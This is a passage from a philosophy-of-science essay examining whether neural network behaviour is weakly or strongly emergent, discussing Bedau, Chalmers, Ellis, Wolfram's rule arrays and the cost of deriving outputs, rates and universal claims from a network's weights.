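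The claim of irreducibility in principle fails once the base includes the weights. Havlík accepts the main premise against it, that a trained network with fixed weights produces the same output for the same input. Yet he writes that one cannot determine in advance whether a model will recognise the next picture of a cat, because no algorithmic rules exist for checking this. The forward pass is such a rule, since someone who has the weights and the pixel values can work out the label before the network runs by doing the same arithmetic.

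Havlík could reply that this is just running the network. He compares neural networks with cellular automata such as Life and cites Bedau's definition, though he prefers the term "realisation" to "simulation", meaning that one can find out a system's properties only by making them occur. But this is a claim of weak emergence, and Bedau's definition assumes that a derivation exists. Much of what Havlík says about complexity and sensitivity supports this weaker claim, which could be true even though the stronger one is false.

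Nobody can recover a network's weights from its behaviour alone, because many different networks compute the same function. In the exclusive-or network, for example, doubling the weights going into *h*₁ and halving the weight coming out of it changes no output. This limit has little bearing on strong emergence, which requires that the whole cannot be deduced from its parts.

In other passages Havlík takes the training set-up as the base. He argues that one cannot predict from the data which abilities a model will acquire, and that the only way to find out is to train it. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result of training as much as replacing all the initial weights with new random values. This shows only that the calculator would need the exact initial weights, which exist because computers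 store weights with a finite number of digits. Given these weights and the order of the examples, the calculator could carry out the training itself. If the base contains only the data and the architecture, the abilities do not follow from it, because different initial weights lead to different networks. But that is because the description of the base is incomplete, as a description of Life would be if it gave the rule without the starting pattern.

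An ability can also seem more novel than it is if one forgets how much the training data contain. Krakauer and colleagues point out that claims of emergence for language models become weaker the more information about the world is already present in language. A language model's knowledge of geography is surprising if one thinks of the base only as "a program that predicts the next word", but less so if one includes the text of thousands of travel guides and encyclopaedias. Such surprise concerns only weak emergence in Chalmers's sense.

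Like Havlík, Schmickl (2022) moves from "no model predicts it" to a strong claim, in his case about the Game of Life. For *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, he ran the game 3,030 times on a 201 by 201 grid with its edges joined, starting from random patterns of different densities. If between roughly 7% and 70% of the cells were alive at the start, the share after 5,000 steps was usually close to 2.9%. Simple equations for population growth can reproduce such figures once fitted to the runs, but a model built only from the rules for single cells failed to predict them. Schmickl therefore suggests that the density is strongly emergent, and he thinks the burden of proof should fall on anyone who calls a phenomenon weakly emergent. But each of his runs derived a final density from the rules and a starting pattern. He uses "strong" for properties that one cannot predict from the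 rules without simulation, which is close to what Bedau means by "weak".

### Why the same question can get different answers

A chatbot may give two different answers to the same question. Havlík mentions two sources of this variation, one of which is the random draw of the next token. Engineers can adjust this draw. A low "temperature" makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, while a setting called top-k restricts the draw to the *k* most probable tokens. The base includes the results of these draws as well as the weights and the input, so the draws do not prevent one from deducing the output. Even without their results, one can deduce the probability of every possible continuation, which is often what researchers want to know.

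The other source is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it begins with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it begins with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split large sums among many threads, and the order in which they combine the partial results can vary from run to run. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can decide which scores higher. If the program picks a different token, the next forward pass has a different input, and the texts from the two runs may differ more and more.

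Because of rounding, a file of weights is an incomplete base for deducing an exact rollout. The deduction also requires the number format, the hardware and the order of the operations. But these are all facts about the lower level, and the output can be deduced once they are known.

Ellis (2020) makes a more radical version of the objection in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*. He argues that microscopic data do not fix later events, because quantum events are unpredictable even in principle and their effects can grow. One of his examples is an error in a computer's memory caused by a cosmic ray. He adds that in chaotic systems such as a convecting fluid, nobody can specify the initial state with infinite precision. This point about precision does not apply to a digital network, whose weights have finitely many digits. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in a stored weight, but the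 flipped bit is then part of the base, and the output follows from the altered weight. An unpredictable part does not make the whole strongly emergent, since otherwise a detector next to a single radioactive atom would form a strongly emergent system.

### Derivations that borrow concepts

George Ellis, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, has an objection that does not depend on chance. He accepts Chalmers's definitions but asks where the concepts in a derivation come from. In what Ellis calls a strong derivation, which indicates weak emergence, all the necessary variables come from the lower level by a generic procedure such as averaging. A weak derivation, which indicates strong emergence, also requires concepts that come from knowing the higher level.

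Ellis's main examples come from solid-state physics. To explain how a transistor works, physicists begin with an equation for all the ions and electrons. They then sort the electrons into those bound to ions and those free to move, and treat the heavy ions as almost stationary. According to Ellis, nobody could take these steps without already knowing about the crystal. He quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who wrote that no one had come close to deriving Ohm's law from microscopic principles without assumptions they would hardly make unless they knew the desired result. Ellis concludes that semiconductors are strongly emergent, and so are digital computers, because the basic equation alone does not lead to the logical branching in a program. If he is right, the same applies to neural networks, since they run on digital computers.

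A similar argument is possible one level up, with the weights as the base. Templeton and colleagues identified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge by looking at the texts and images on which it was active and recognising what these had in common, not by finding the concept of a bridge among the weights. Ellis would also point to multiple realisability, the fact that many different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level one. Countless sets of weights would yield a detector for the bridge, and we can't say what they have in common without mentioning the bridge.

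However, a derivation can use an outside concept without relying on an outside fact. The equations of the small network don't contain "exclusive-or" either, but once a reader supplies the definition, the arithmetic shows whether the network satisfies it. Chalmers's ideal reasoner already has the concepts it needs, and his definition concerns whether the truths follow from the base. The physicists' case is different if, as Leggett thought, they use their knowledge of the result as a premise, for instance to justify an approximation. A forward pass needs no such premise. It is an exact calculation with the numbers in the file, so it is a strong derivation even by Ellis's standard. But an explanation in terms of named features is usually a weak derivation in his sense, because researchers choose the names after studying the network's responses. This matters for anyone who hopes to work out a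 network's behaviour from its weights without examining any examples.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, describes such cases more cautiously. In The Brains Blog's *4. Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, he uses the term conceptual emergence for cases where people need new concepts to understand or effectively represent a phenomenon. His example is an image-recognition network whose inner layers were opaque until researchers found a way to map the activations back to patterns of pixels. The first layer turned out to represent edges, the next one combinations of edges, and so on up to whole objects. Each layer needs its own vocabulary, but the impression of emergence fades once one sees how the layer builds on the previous one. Humphreys leaves open whether these patterns reflect the network's own representations or are an artefact of the mapping.

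Ellis also replies to the claim that microscopic facts settle everything. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested to him that one could in principle trace the growth of an embryo atom by atom. Ellis agrees but objects that the record would not show what was driving the events. The same objection applies to a printout of a billion activations. It is a serious objection about explanation, but anyone who makes it concedes that the outcome follows from the microscopic facts.

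### Meaning and reference

Some descriptions of a network's behaviour depend partly on facts outside the network. Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra". The weights and the input determine that these letters appear, but whether the answer is correct also depends on what English speakers mean by "Canberra" and "Australia" and on where the Australian parliament sits. If the government moved to another city, the same network with the same activations would be giving a wrong answer.

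Havlík comes close to this point when he discusses prompts. He observes that someone looking only at the neurons sees just patterns of active and inactive units, and cannot tell a reasonable input from a meaningless one, or an instruction from the rest of a task. He concludes that the model's behaviour is emergent and depends only on its structure and inner workings. But his observation could equally support the opposite conclusion, that some of what people say about a model's behaviour depends on things outside the model.

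Nobody could deduce whether the model tells the truth from its weights and input alone, because truthfulness also depends on the facts the model describes, just as a map's accuracy depends on the land. If the base includes the relevant facts about Australia and the English language, truthfulness can be deduced, so it is not strongly emergent. Chalmers thinks that if anything besides consciousness turned out to be strongly emergent, it would inherit this status from consciousness. Philosophers who believe that meaning depends on conscious understanding might argue that meaning is such a case.

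In practice, this means that some universal claims about neural networks require evidence beyond the network itself. The claim that a model never outputs a particular string concerns its weights and possible inputs, but the claim that it never deceives anyone also depends on what its words mean and what is true. A complete analysis of the weights could therefore settle at most part of the claim about deception.

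### When the output becomes the input

In a rollout, the network takes the text it has already produced as input. Suppose a model adding up a bill writes "17 + 25 = 43" and then arrives at a wrong total. It is natural to say that the mistake caused the wrong total. The mistake is a property of the text, which the whole network produced, yet it seems to have changed what the individual neurons did next. This looks like downward causation, the influence of a whole on its own parts, which Bedau's version of strong emergence requires.

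In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel defend downward causation for computers in general. They base their case on what would have happened under other conditions. If an operator had loaded a program for airflow over a wing instead of a chess program, different electrons would have flowed through the transistors. An instruction such as "if the aircraft is too high, reduce engine power" therefore has effects on electrons, although "too high" is not a term of electron physics.

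The best-known argument against irreducible downward causation is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Applied to the bill, it runs as follows. The text contains a mistake because it consists of certain tokens in a certain order. Those tokens, as numbers in the input, and the weights are together sufficient to cause the next activations. Unlike the death of a man whose heart is hit by two bullets at the same moment, the activations do not have two separate sufficient causes. So the mistake's influence is either identical to that of the tokens or nonexistent.

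Ellis rejects the premise that the lower level is causally complete. He argues that the basic theory of particles gives the right results for a crystal only after physicists add phonons, which are vibrations of the whole lattice that behave like particles. Whether or not he is right about crystals, the formula for a network's next activations needs no additions. Downward causation in Chalmers's sense would require special laws for certain configurations, like those he imagined for particles. Under such a law, a network's activations after a mistaken sum would differ from the values calculated from the weights and the tokens. Anyone can check for a difference by repeating the calculation, and an engineer who found one too large to be a rounding error would look for a fault in the chip or the code.

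The example of the two programs is compatible with Kim's argument, because a program in a computer's memory is also a pattern of electric charges, and loading a different one changes the lower level too. Ellis and Drossel accept that the lower-level state at any moment fixes the higher-level state at that moment, but they deny that it fixes what happens later. Ellis (2024) argues in *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* that this is because a computer is an open system whose user keeps feeding in information. This is correct, and a chatbot's weights and the first message likewise do not determine a long conversation, because they do not determine what the user will type next. The same is true of a model that searches the internet. But the later messages and web pages are external conditions in Bedau's sense, and the calculator needs them as part of the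 base. Without outside input, each new token in a rollout follows from the earlier tokens, the weights and the random draws.

Training contains a similar loop, in which the performance of the whole network, as measured by the loss, alters individual weights. But the training program computes both the loss and the weight changes by ordinary arithmetic from the weights, activations and examples, so this too is a case of parts influencing parts, through a number that summarises them.

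We can still blame the mistake for the wrong total. Many different texts could contain a mistaken sum and lead to a wrong total in much the same way. Wilson's weaker kind of emergence, in which a higher-level feature has some of the causal powers of its base and no new ones, fits this case well. The mistake has the tokens' powers to affect the total, but not the powers that depend on their exact wording, such as the power to affect the style of the next sentence.

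### Consciousness

Chalmers has a second argument, besides the colour-blind scientist, that consciousness is strongly emergent, which he considers the one clear case. A world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious seems coherent. If it is, physical facts do not entail facts about consciousness. By the same reasoning, if some neural network were conscious, nobody could deduce this from its weights and activations alone. The argument does not settle whether any network is conscious, and philosophers who think a full physical description would entail the facts about experience deny that such a world is coherent. Consciousness would also not by itself make a network's behaviour strongly emergent because, as Chalmers allows, it might have no effect on matter. The network's outputs could still be deduced unless consciousness changed the arithmetic that produces them.

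## What "only by simulation" means for a network

The weights, wiring and input entail everything a network outputs, so its behaviour is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation, and resultant otherwise. Bedau illustrated this condition mainly with cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Neural networks only partly resemble these automata, which apply one short rule at every step and can run indefinitely.

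### Time, rule and external conditions

Simulation in Bedau's sense need not involve a computer model. Natural systems trivially simulate themselves by running. Anyone who simulates a neural network by doing its arithmetic, even on paper, is running the network itself, whereas a computer model of a storm produces no rain.

Two things could play the part of time, the layers in a forward pass or the tokens in a rollout.

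| Term in the definition | Forward pass | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Neurons | Tokens |
| State | The activations in one layer | The text so far |
| One step | One layer | One forward pass and the choice of a token |
| Microdynamic | Each layer's own weights | The whole network, the same at every step |
| External conditions | The input | The prompt, the random draws and any later messages |
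| Example of a macrostate | The label is "cat" | The total of the bill is wrong |

The weights could also be classed as external conditions. The microdynamic would then be the instruction to multiply, add and apply the ReLU, and the weights would be starting values that never change. The choice doesn't affect what one can derive, because the definition allows a derivation to use both the microdynamic and the external conditions.

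Networks lack the locality that Bedau expects of most microdynamics. A neuron in an MLP layer takes input from the whole layer below, and attention lets a token draw on every earlier token. But his 1997 definition does not require locality, so networks can still meet it.

### Different weights at every layer

A more serious misfit is that a forward pass does not iterate one rule. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, as if the Game of Life had a new rule at every step. A forward pass can be described as iterating the single rule "apply the weights of the layer you have reached", but that rule contains the entire network. The rule of Life takes two sentences to state, whereas the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters. Most of the complexity of a forward pass is therefore already in the rule, rather than produced by repetition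 as it mostly is in Life.

This removes one kind of shortcut. We can predict a glider's path forever because the rule is the same at every step, but no similar argument works from layer to layer in a network.

A rollout does iterate one rule, so the argument can work there. Suppose the program always picks the most probable token and the model's context window holds only the last 1,000 tokens. If the same 1,000 tokens ever recur, the text must repeat from then on, and we can write out the rest without running the network again. The number of possible windows is finite, so a repetition must eventually occur, though it could take an extremely long time.

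### No growing number of steps

Bedau borrows a test from 1986 work on chaos by the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues. When a system needs simulation, the effort of predicting it grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead the prediction reaches. This test can't be applied to a forward pass, because the number of layers is fixed and only the final output is of interest. A rollout can grow longer, but most texts people care about stop after a few thousand tokens.

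The remaining option is to compare a method's work with that of a forward pass. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. This estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which require a lot of computation in long texts. For a model with 67 million parameters, it comes to 134 million operations per token. A method that reliably found the same token with one million operations would be a shortcut, but one that needed 130 million would hardly count.

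There is no natural line between these. Bedau had already allowed for degrees of weak emergence, and *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau 2008) takes no position on how to measure them. The most precise proposal Bedau knows of is Paul Hovda's, which defines the amount of simulation effort a derivation requires.

### Where simulation ends and other reasoning begins

Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites the philosopher Alan Baker, who reads "simulation" as iterating a system's microdynamic one time step at a time. In 2010, Baker doubted that this reading is precise enough to support Bedau's definition of weak emergence. If the boundaries of simulation are arbitrary, so are the boundaries of weak emergence. Baker does accept that Bedau's definition does not depend on anyone's abilities. The definition of an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of two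 integers is also objective, even though it mentions what people can do.

Bedau lets the choice of a system's parts vary with our interests. An investor, for example, is a part in a model of a market and a whole in a model of her own neurons. Baker asks what would then prevent someone from dividing a system absurdly. He imagines a fluid that flows round a sphere at one constant speed in the northern half and another in the southern half. Two simple formulas give the position of every point at any time. Yet someone could call the halves the parts, note that each needs its own calculation, and conclude that the flow is weakly emergent. Baker replies that a simulation must also go through every moment in turn, whereas the formulas give the positions at any time directly. He adds that when a system changes continuously, the length of a moment is also a choice.

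Networks do have natural moments, but the number of steps still depends on how one divides the network into parts. One can treat the whole network as a single part, so that a forward pass is one step with nothing left to iterate, or treat each multiplication as a step and count 67 million per token. Counting arithmetic operations removes most of this freedom, since the total stays about the same however one groups them.

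Baker also argues that simulation cannot be sharply separated from ordinary mathematical reasoning, even in Bedau's own example of the R pentomino. The grid is infinite, so people skip the empty regions, knowing that a dead cell with no living neighbours stays dead. After 1,103 steps, they have to reason about the remaining blocks and blinkers to conclude that the growth is over for good, because no further simulation could show it. A defender of the definition can answer, as Baker notes, that the derivation still contains a long stretch of simulation that nobody knows how to avoid. Anyone who gives this answer, though, concedes that the derivation is part simulation and part reasoning.

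A calculation of a network's output can also be a mixture of simulation and shortcut. A ReLU unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so a program can skip every multiplication by its outgoing weights. If nine in ten units output zero, this saves nine tenths of the multiplications for the next layer. The saving resembles ignoring the empty cells, and most people would still call the procedure a simulation. A program that could also predict which units would output zero would save more, and one that computed the output from a handful of units would look like a shortcut. Reporting how much work a method saves is more informative than arguing over whether it still counts as simulation.

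### Explanatory incompressibility

By 2008 Bedau was defining weak emergence in terms of explanation. A macro property is weakly emergent if the system's micro properties explain it, but only in an especially complicated way. He calls such an explanation incompressible because there is no shorter way to give it than "crawling the causal web", or following the system's local causes and effects one by one. He notes that his earlier word "derivation" did not commit him to the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that explaining an event means deducing it from laws.

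Deriving a network's output is very different from explaining it, because a forward pass derives the output perfectly without helping most readers understand it. Bedau accepts the histories of the individual cells as one explanation of a glider gun's stream, but Baker thinks they can only predict it. He compares them with the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, for which a computer checked a very large number of separate cases. Most mathematicians find the proof unsatisfying, he writes, because it does not show why the theorem is true.

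In his 2008 paper, Bedau examines several grounds for the charge that weak emergence is just in the mind. Some philosophers contrast it with emergence that includes irreducible downward causation, and conclude that anything less concerns only our knowledge. Others suspect that people call a phenomenon emergent merely because they have not yet found the simple explanation. Another complaint is that explanations are "complex" only relative to human minds. Bedau answers that the complexity lies in the web of causes, which has the same structure whether or not anyone tries to explain it. A few authors accept the charge and welcome it, arguing that something in the mind certainly exists and requires no extra metaphysical assumptions.

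His answer is fairly strong for neural networks. Whether a shorter calculation exists that gives the same outputs as a particular set of weights is a mathematical question, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone has found that calculation.

*Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) disputes Bedau's claim that the observer's knowledge is irrelevant. It defines emergence relative to an observer equipped with a formal theory and argues that explanatory incompressibility is equivalent to this definition. If the observer may have any theory, what counts as emergent will vary with the theory. In an extreme case, the theory might already contain the network's answers, and the observer would need hardly any further information to state them. Bedau's claim survives if general mathematics is excluded from the length of the explanation but any facts about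 this particular network's outputs are counted.

### Why a lookup table is not a shortcut

Baker shows how easily an argument's premises can include the answer. Suppose someone argues that growth is bounded because the starting pattern is an R pentomino and growth from an R pentomino is bounded. The argument is valid and involves no simulation. The equivalent for a network would be "The input is this photograph, and for this photograph the network outputs 'cat', so it outputs 'cat'."

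Nobody could know the second premise without running the network or hearing from someone who had. But this objection concerns how people come to know things, while Bedau's definition concerns which derivations exist. Baker considers a different remedy, requiring a derivation to be general. The argument about the photograph would fail this test because it is useless for any other photograph. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to ask whether a shortcut exists for a single output, because there is always a very short program that prints "cat". The question has to be whether some method works for this input and many others.

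A shortcut must be more than general. A table listing a network's output for every possible input would be completely general, and looking up an entry would take far less computation than a forward pass. If such tables counted as shortcuts, every finite network would have one, and no network's behaviour could be weakly emergent.

The table is too long to count as a shortcut. For inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need a row for each of the 10^4,699 possibilities, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Bedau excludes reasoners with "magical abilities" such as infinite storage, but this table is finite, so ruling it out requires a stricter limit. A reasonable limit is that a shortcut and everything it relies on should together be no longer than the weights it replaces.

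A network without ReLUs provides an example of a real shortcut. Suppose it has 100 layers of 1,000 units each, and every layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. The network has 100 million weights, and a forward pass takes 200 million operations. But multiplying by one table and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product, so a single merged table with a million entries can replace all 100. Each input then takes only two million operations. Merging the tables takes about 200 billion operations, which is about how many the merged table saves over 1,000 inputs. Unlike the lookup table, the merged table is shorter than the original network as well as faster. This particular method fails when there are ReLUs between the layers.

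The length of a state's description is different from the amount of computation needed to reach that state, but writers who describe weak emergence as "incompressibility" sometimes conflate the two. *The problem of what exists* treats a system without explanatory shortcuts as one without a shorter description. Berenstain objects that a state reachable only by simulation may still be easy to describe. For example, a regular pattern of cells can be described much more briefly than by listing every cell, however long the pattern took to form.

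Berenstain draws on this distinction to criticise Bedau's definition, which counts purely random macrostates as weakly emergent as long as nobody can derive them without simulation. She requires a weakly emergent macrostate to be compressible as well, meaning that it has some pattern. The two definitions could give different results for a network that had memorised thousands of photographs with random labels. There might be no way to derive its answers to those photographs without simulation, in which case they would be weakly emergent under Bedau's definition. They would not be under Berenstain's, because they would certainly have no pattern. Her condition may well match what people mean by "emergence". It has less bearing on bottom-up understanding, because predicting the random labels takes the same work under either definition.

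### One output, a rate and a universal claim

People may want to derive a network's output for one input, how often it gives a certain kind of output over a range of inputs, or whether it ever gives that output. The exclusive-or network from the previous section is small enough that one can derive all three exactly. If *s* is the sum of its two inputs, its output is *y* = ReLU(*s*) − 2ReLU(*s* − 1).

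For the inputs 0.3 and 0.4, *s* and the output are both 0.7. This calculation simulates the network, and it has hardly any steps to cut.

Now suppose both inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want to know how often the output exceeds 0.5. The formula simplifies to *y* = *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and to *y* = 2 − *s* when *s* is greater than 1. The output therefore exceeds 0.5 exactly when *s* is between 0.5 and 1.5. If we draw all pairs of inputs as a square, the pairs outside this range form two triangles in opposite corners, each with an eighth of the area, so the output exceeds 0.5 three quarters of the time. Running the network on random inputs would give only an estimate of this figure.

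Finally, the output never exceeds 1, whatever the inputs. It is 0 when *s* is negative, *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 2 − *s*, which is less than 1, when *s* is greater than 1. These three cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no number of runs could do.

No one can yet rely on such formulas for a language model, and simulation helps much more with some of the three questions than with others. A single output is easy to compute. For a model with 67 million parameters and an input of 1,000 tokens, a forward pass takes about 1.3 × 10^11 operations. At full speed, a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second would finish in about 0.13 milliseconds.

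Estimating a rate also takes little compute. The same machine could run the model on 10,000 random inputs of this length in less than two seconds. If 200 of the outputs were of the kind in question, the estimate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs. If none of the 10,000 outputs were of that kind, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.03%. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion runs.

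These figures hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution, so they don't apply to a user who searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. An estimate is also not a derivation in the strict sense, because it lacks the certainty that Bedau requires. A random sample of a network's outputs is still better evidence than experience with a few runs of 2-2 Life, because we can use statistical theory to bound the likely error. Calculating the exact rate by simulation alone would require running the network on every input in the distribution.

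Universal claims have the same requirement, and estimates cannot establish them. One run can refute the claim that a model never outputs a certain word, but 10,000 runs without the word do not prove it. Baker argues that simulation can never establish a claim about all future states of a system that runs forever. A network with a limited input length is different, because an ideal calculator could try every input. The following table shows how long the same machine would take.

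| Length of input | Possible inputs | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 11 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1.6 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10^18 | 106,000 years |
| 1,000 tokens | about 10^4,699 | about 10^4,688 years |

More computing power helps little. A million machines would cut the time needed to check every four-token input to about five weeks, but checking every five-token input would still take about 6,600 years. Proving a universal claim about inputs of ordinary length therefore requires an argument that covers many inputs at once, like the one about the exclusive-or network.

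If no such argument exists, the claim is still derivable in principle, so it is weakly rather than strongly emergent. Bedau describes properties like this, derivable only by an infeasible or infinite simulation, as slightly more emergent than his standard cases. *The problem of what exists* suggests a way to resist classifying them as weakly emergent. It separates weak from strong emergence by whether a complete microscopic account is possible in principle, and considers what happens to this test in a universe with finite computing power. If "in principle" meant "with all the computing power in the universe", some universal claims about ordinary networks would count as strongly emergent, but only because of their size, without any new law or causal power.

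Whether a behaviour is weakly emergent depends on the question being asked about the network as well as on the network itself. There might be no faster way to predict a network's individual outputs than to run it, but still a short proof that it never produces a particular output. For example, a very large negative bias on one token's score could stop the model from ever choosing that token, whatever the rest of the network computes.

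### Earlier classifications of networks

Several authors have called neural networks emergent in a weak sense, mostly in passing and on general grounds. Chalmers counted connectionist networks as an example in 1990 because their simple mechanisms produce complex and interesting behaviour, but such behaviour might still be predictable without simulation. Bedau includes neural networks in complexity science and attributes weak emergence in general to large numbers of nonlinear, context-dependent interactions. Havlík, who examined language models in more detail, also cites their nonlinearity, their sensitivity to small changes and their resemblance to cellular automata.

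None of these properties rules out a shortcut. The exclusive-or network is nonlinear, which prevents its layers from being merged, yet its formula has only a few pieces. Behaviour that depends on context can also be simple to predict, as in Bedau's example of Spreading Life, a cellular automaton in which a dead cell comes alive if it has at least one living neighbour and living cells never die. Whether a dead cell comes alive depends entirely on its neighbours, yet a single living cell always grows into a square of (2*n* + 1)² cells after *n* steps.

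Chaotic systems can have shortcuts too, although Bedau regards chaos as one source of weak emergence among others. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Any small error in the starting number doubles at each step, which is characteristic of chaos. But the result after *n* steps is just the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number.

A network's resemblance to cellular automata is weak evidence that its behavior can be predicted only by simulation, because some cellular automata have shortcuts and others apparently do not. Better evidence would come from people who tried hard to find a shortcut for a particular network and a stated kind of question, and recorded how much computation they saved.

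## Computational irreducibility and the limits on shortcuts

Looking for shortcuts one network at a time is slow, and a failed search proves little. Some researchers have therefore asked whether there are general reasons to expect shortcuts to be rare. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with less work than running the process takes, and he argues that trained networks typically rely on such processes. If he is right, much of their behaviour is weakly emergent. Computer scientists have instead proved theorems about how hard it is to answer questions about whole classes of networks.

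### Wolfram's rule arrays

For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram wanted trainable systems simple enough that he could draw everything that happens inside them. His main model, the rule array, is a variant of a cellular automaton with a single row of black and white cells. An ordinary automaton applies the same rule to every cell at every step, while a rule array has a separate entry for each cell at each step that selects one of two rules. These entries correspond to a neural network's weights.

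One experiment used rules 4 and 146 from Wolfram's list of the 256 simplest automata. Under rule 4, a cell is black at the next step only if it is black now and both its neighbours are white. Under rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The task was to find an array in which the pattern that grows from one black cell lasts for exactly 50 steps. The training program repeatedly changed one entry at random, ran the array, and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

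This worked easily, and different random changes led to different arrays. Most produced intricate patterns in which Wolfram could see no method, and which seemed to him just to "happen to work". He notes that training normally doesn't find a very simple solution, in which every entry but one selects rule 4. Rule 4 keeps a lone black cell black, and a single entry for rule 146, placed at the cell's position on the step when it should disappear, turns it white.

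Other tasks gave similar results. After 50,000 attempted changes, an array learned to compute a function that jumps between two values. The position of a black cell represented the number. Wolfram also trained a conventional ReLU network with about 100 parameters, and its intermediate values looked just as hard to interpret.

He then compared trained arrays with ones designed by hand. One target was the three-input function that defines rule 30, *p* ⊕ *q* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *qr*, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two sides is 1. An engineer can lay out this formula in an array piece by piece. The result is easy to follow but considerably larger than the arrays that training finds.

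Wolfram observes that very simple programs often behave in complicated ways, and he expects most such behaviour to be irreducible. In his view, training searches through these behaviours and keeps whatever fits the examples, much as someone might build a wall from stones lying around instead of making bricks to measure. Nothing in the process favours mechanisms that people can follow. Training produces complicated processes even on very easy tasks, so Wolfram expects the same of large networks. He thinks we could trace every step of such a network, but there would be no general explanation, in terms people can grasp, of why the steps lead to the right answer. He also thinks that forcing networks to be understandable would probably remove the abilities that make them useful.

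Wolfram says, however, that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that one can predict with less work. Physicists can describe a gas by smooth laws without following its molecules, and the training curves of large networks are often smooth too. But he doubts that the pockets in a network will concern anything people want to know. A network might have collective rhythms, like the brain waves in an EEG, that reveal nothing about how it processes information.

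### From looking complicated to being irreducible

Wolfram's evidence for irreducibility is mostly that the pictures look complicated, but a reducible system can look complicated too. Under rule 90, another of the 256 simplest automata, a cell's next value is *a* ⊕ *b*, where *a* and *b* are the values of its left and right neighbours. Started from a random row, it keeps producing rows that look random. But after two steps, each cell's original value has entered the sum twice and cancelled out, so its new value depends only on the original values of the two cells two places away. After four steps it depends only on the cells four places away, and after 1,024 steps on the cells 1,024 places away, so a single operation replaces about half a million cell updates.

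Proofs of irreducibility are rare. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that it is generally difficult to tell whether an automaton that behaves in a complicated way is irreducible. They knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point about emergence in his online notebook, where he writes that failing to deduce a property from the parts shows only that it *may* be impossible to deduce. Wolfram himself writes that training uses processes "we can expect to be" irreducible.

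Israeli and Goldenfeld define irreducibility in the limit of infinitely many steps. That definition fits a 50-step array no better than a forward pass, because both have a fixed number of steps. The alternative is to compare how many operations different methods need, but Wolfram does not report trying to compute his arrays' outputs with fewer operations.

Some of the disorder may come from Wolfram's training method. The program keeps changes that don't affect the result, so entries that have no effect become random over time. His maps of the arrays show large regions of such entries. When he instead chose the most helpful change at each step, starting from a uniform array, training found what he calls a "mechanical" solution to the lifetime task. The same method got stuck on the function that jumps between two values. Neither method is the gradient descent that engineers use for real networks.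 Researchers have found an orderly algorithm in at least one small network trained by gradient descent to do modular addition.

His claim that understandable systems must be less capable is also stronger than his evidence supports. The hand-designed array for rule 30 is larger than the trained ones but computes exactly the same function. For a language model, the extra size might be prohibitive, but the experiments don't show how it would grow.

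### Simple laws in irreducible automata

Even if a network's exact behaviour were irreducible, people might still be able to predict the aspects they care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on cellular automata, first in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single cell that kept only some of the information about it. Then they looked for a new rule that would correctly predict the simplified row. If *f* is the original rule, *g* the new one and *P* the simplification, the condition for every starting row *a* is

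*P*(*f* ᴺᵗ(*a*)) = *g*ᵗ(*P*(*a*)).

Running the original automaton for *N* × *t* steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule for *t* steps. They accepted only exact matches.

Rule 146, which Wolfram used in his arrays, looks random and may well be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and recorded only whether each block was completely black. Under this rule, three neighbouring cells can all be black only if they and the next cell on each side were all black one step earlier. Three steps earlier, nine cells in a row must have been black, and these make up the block and its two neighbours. So a block will be black three steps from now if and only if it and both its neighbours are black now. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, whose future is easy to derive: after 3*t* steps, a block is black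 only if every block within *t* places of it was black at the start. The rest of the pattern remains as hard to predict as before.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications of this general kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether they had failed to simplify the other 16, which include rules 30 and 45, for a deep reason or because their computers were too slow to try larger blocks.

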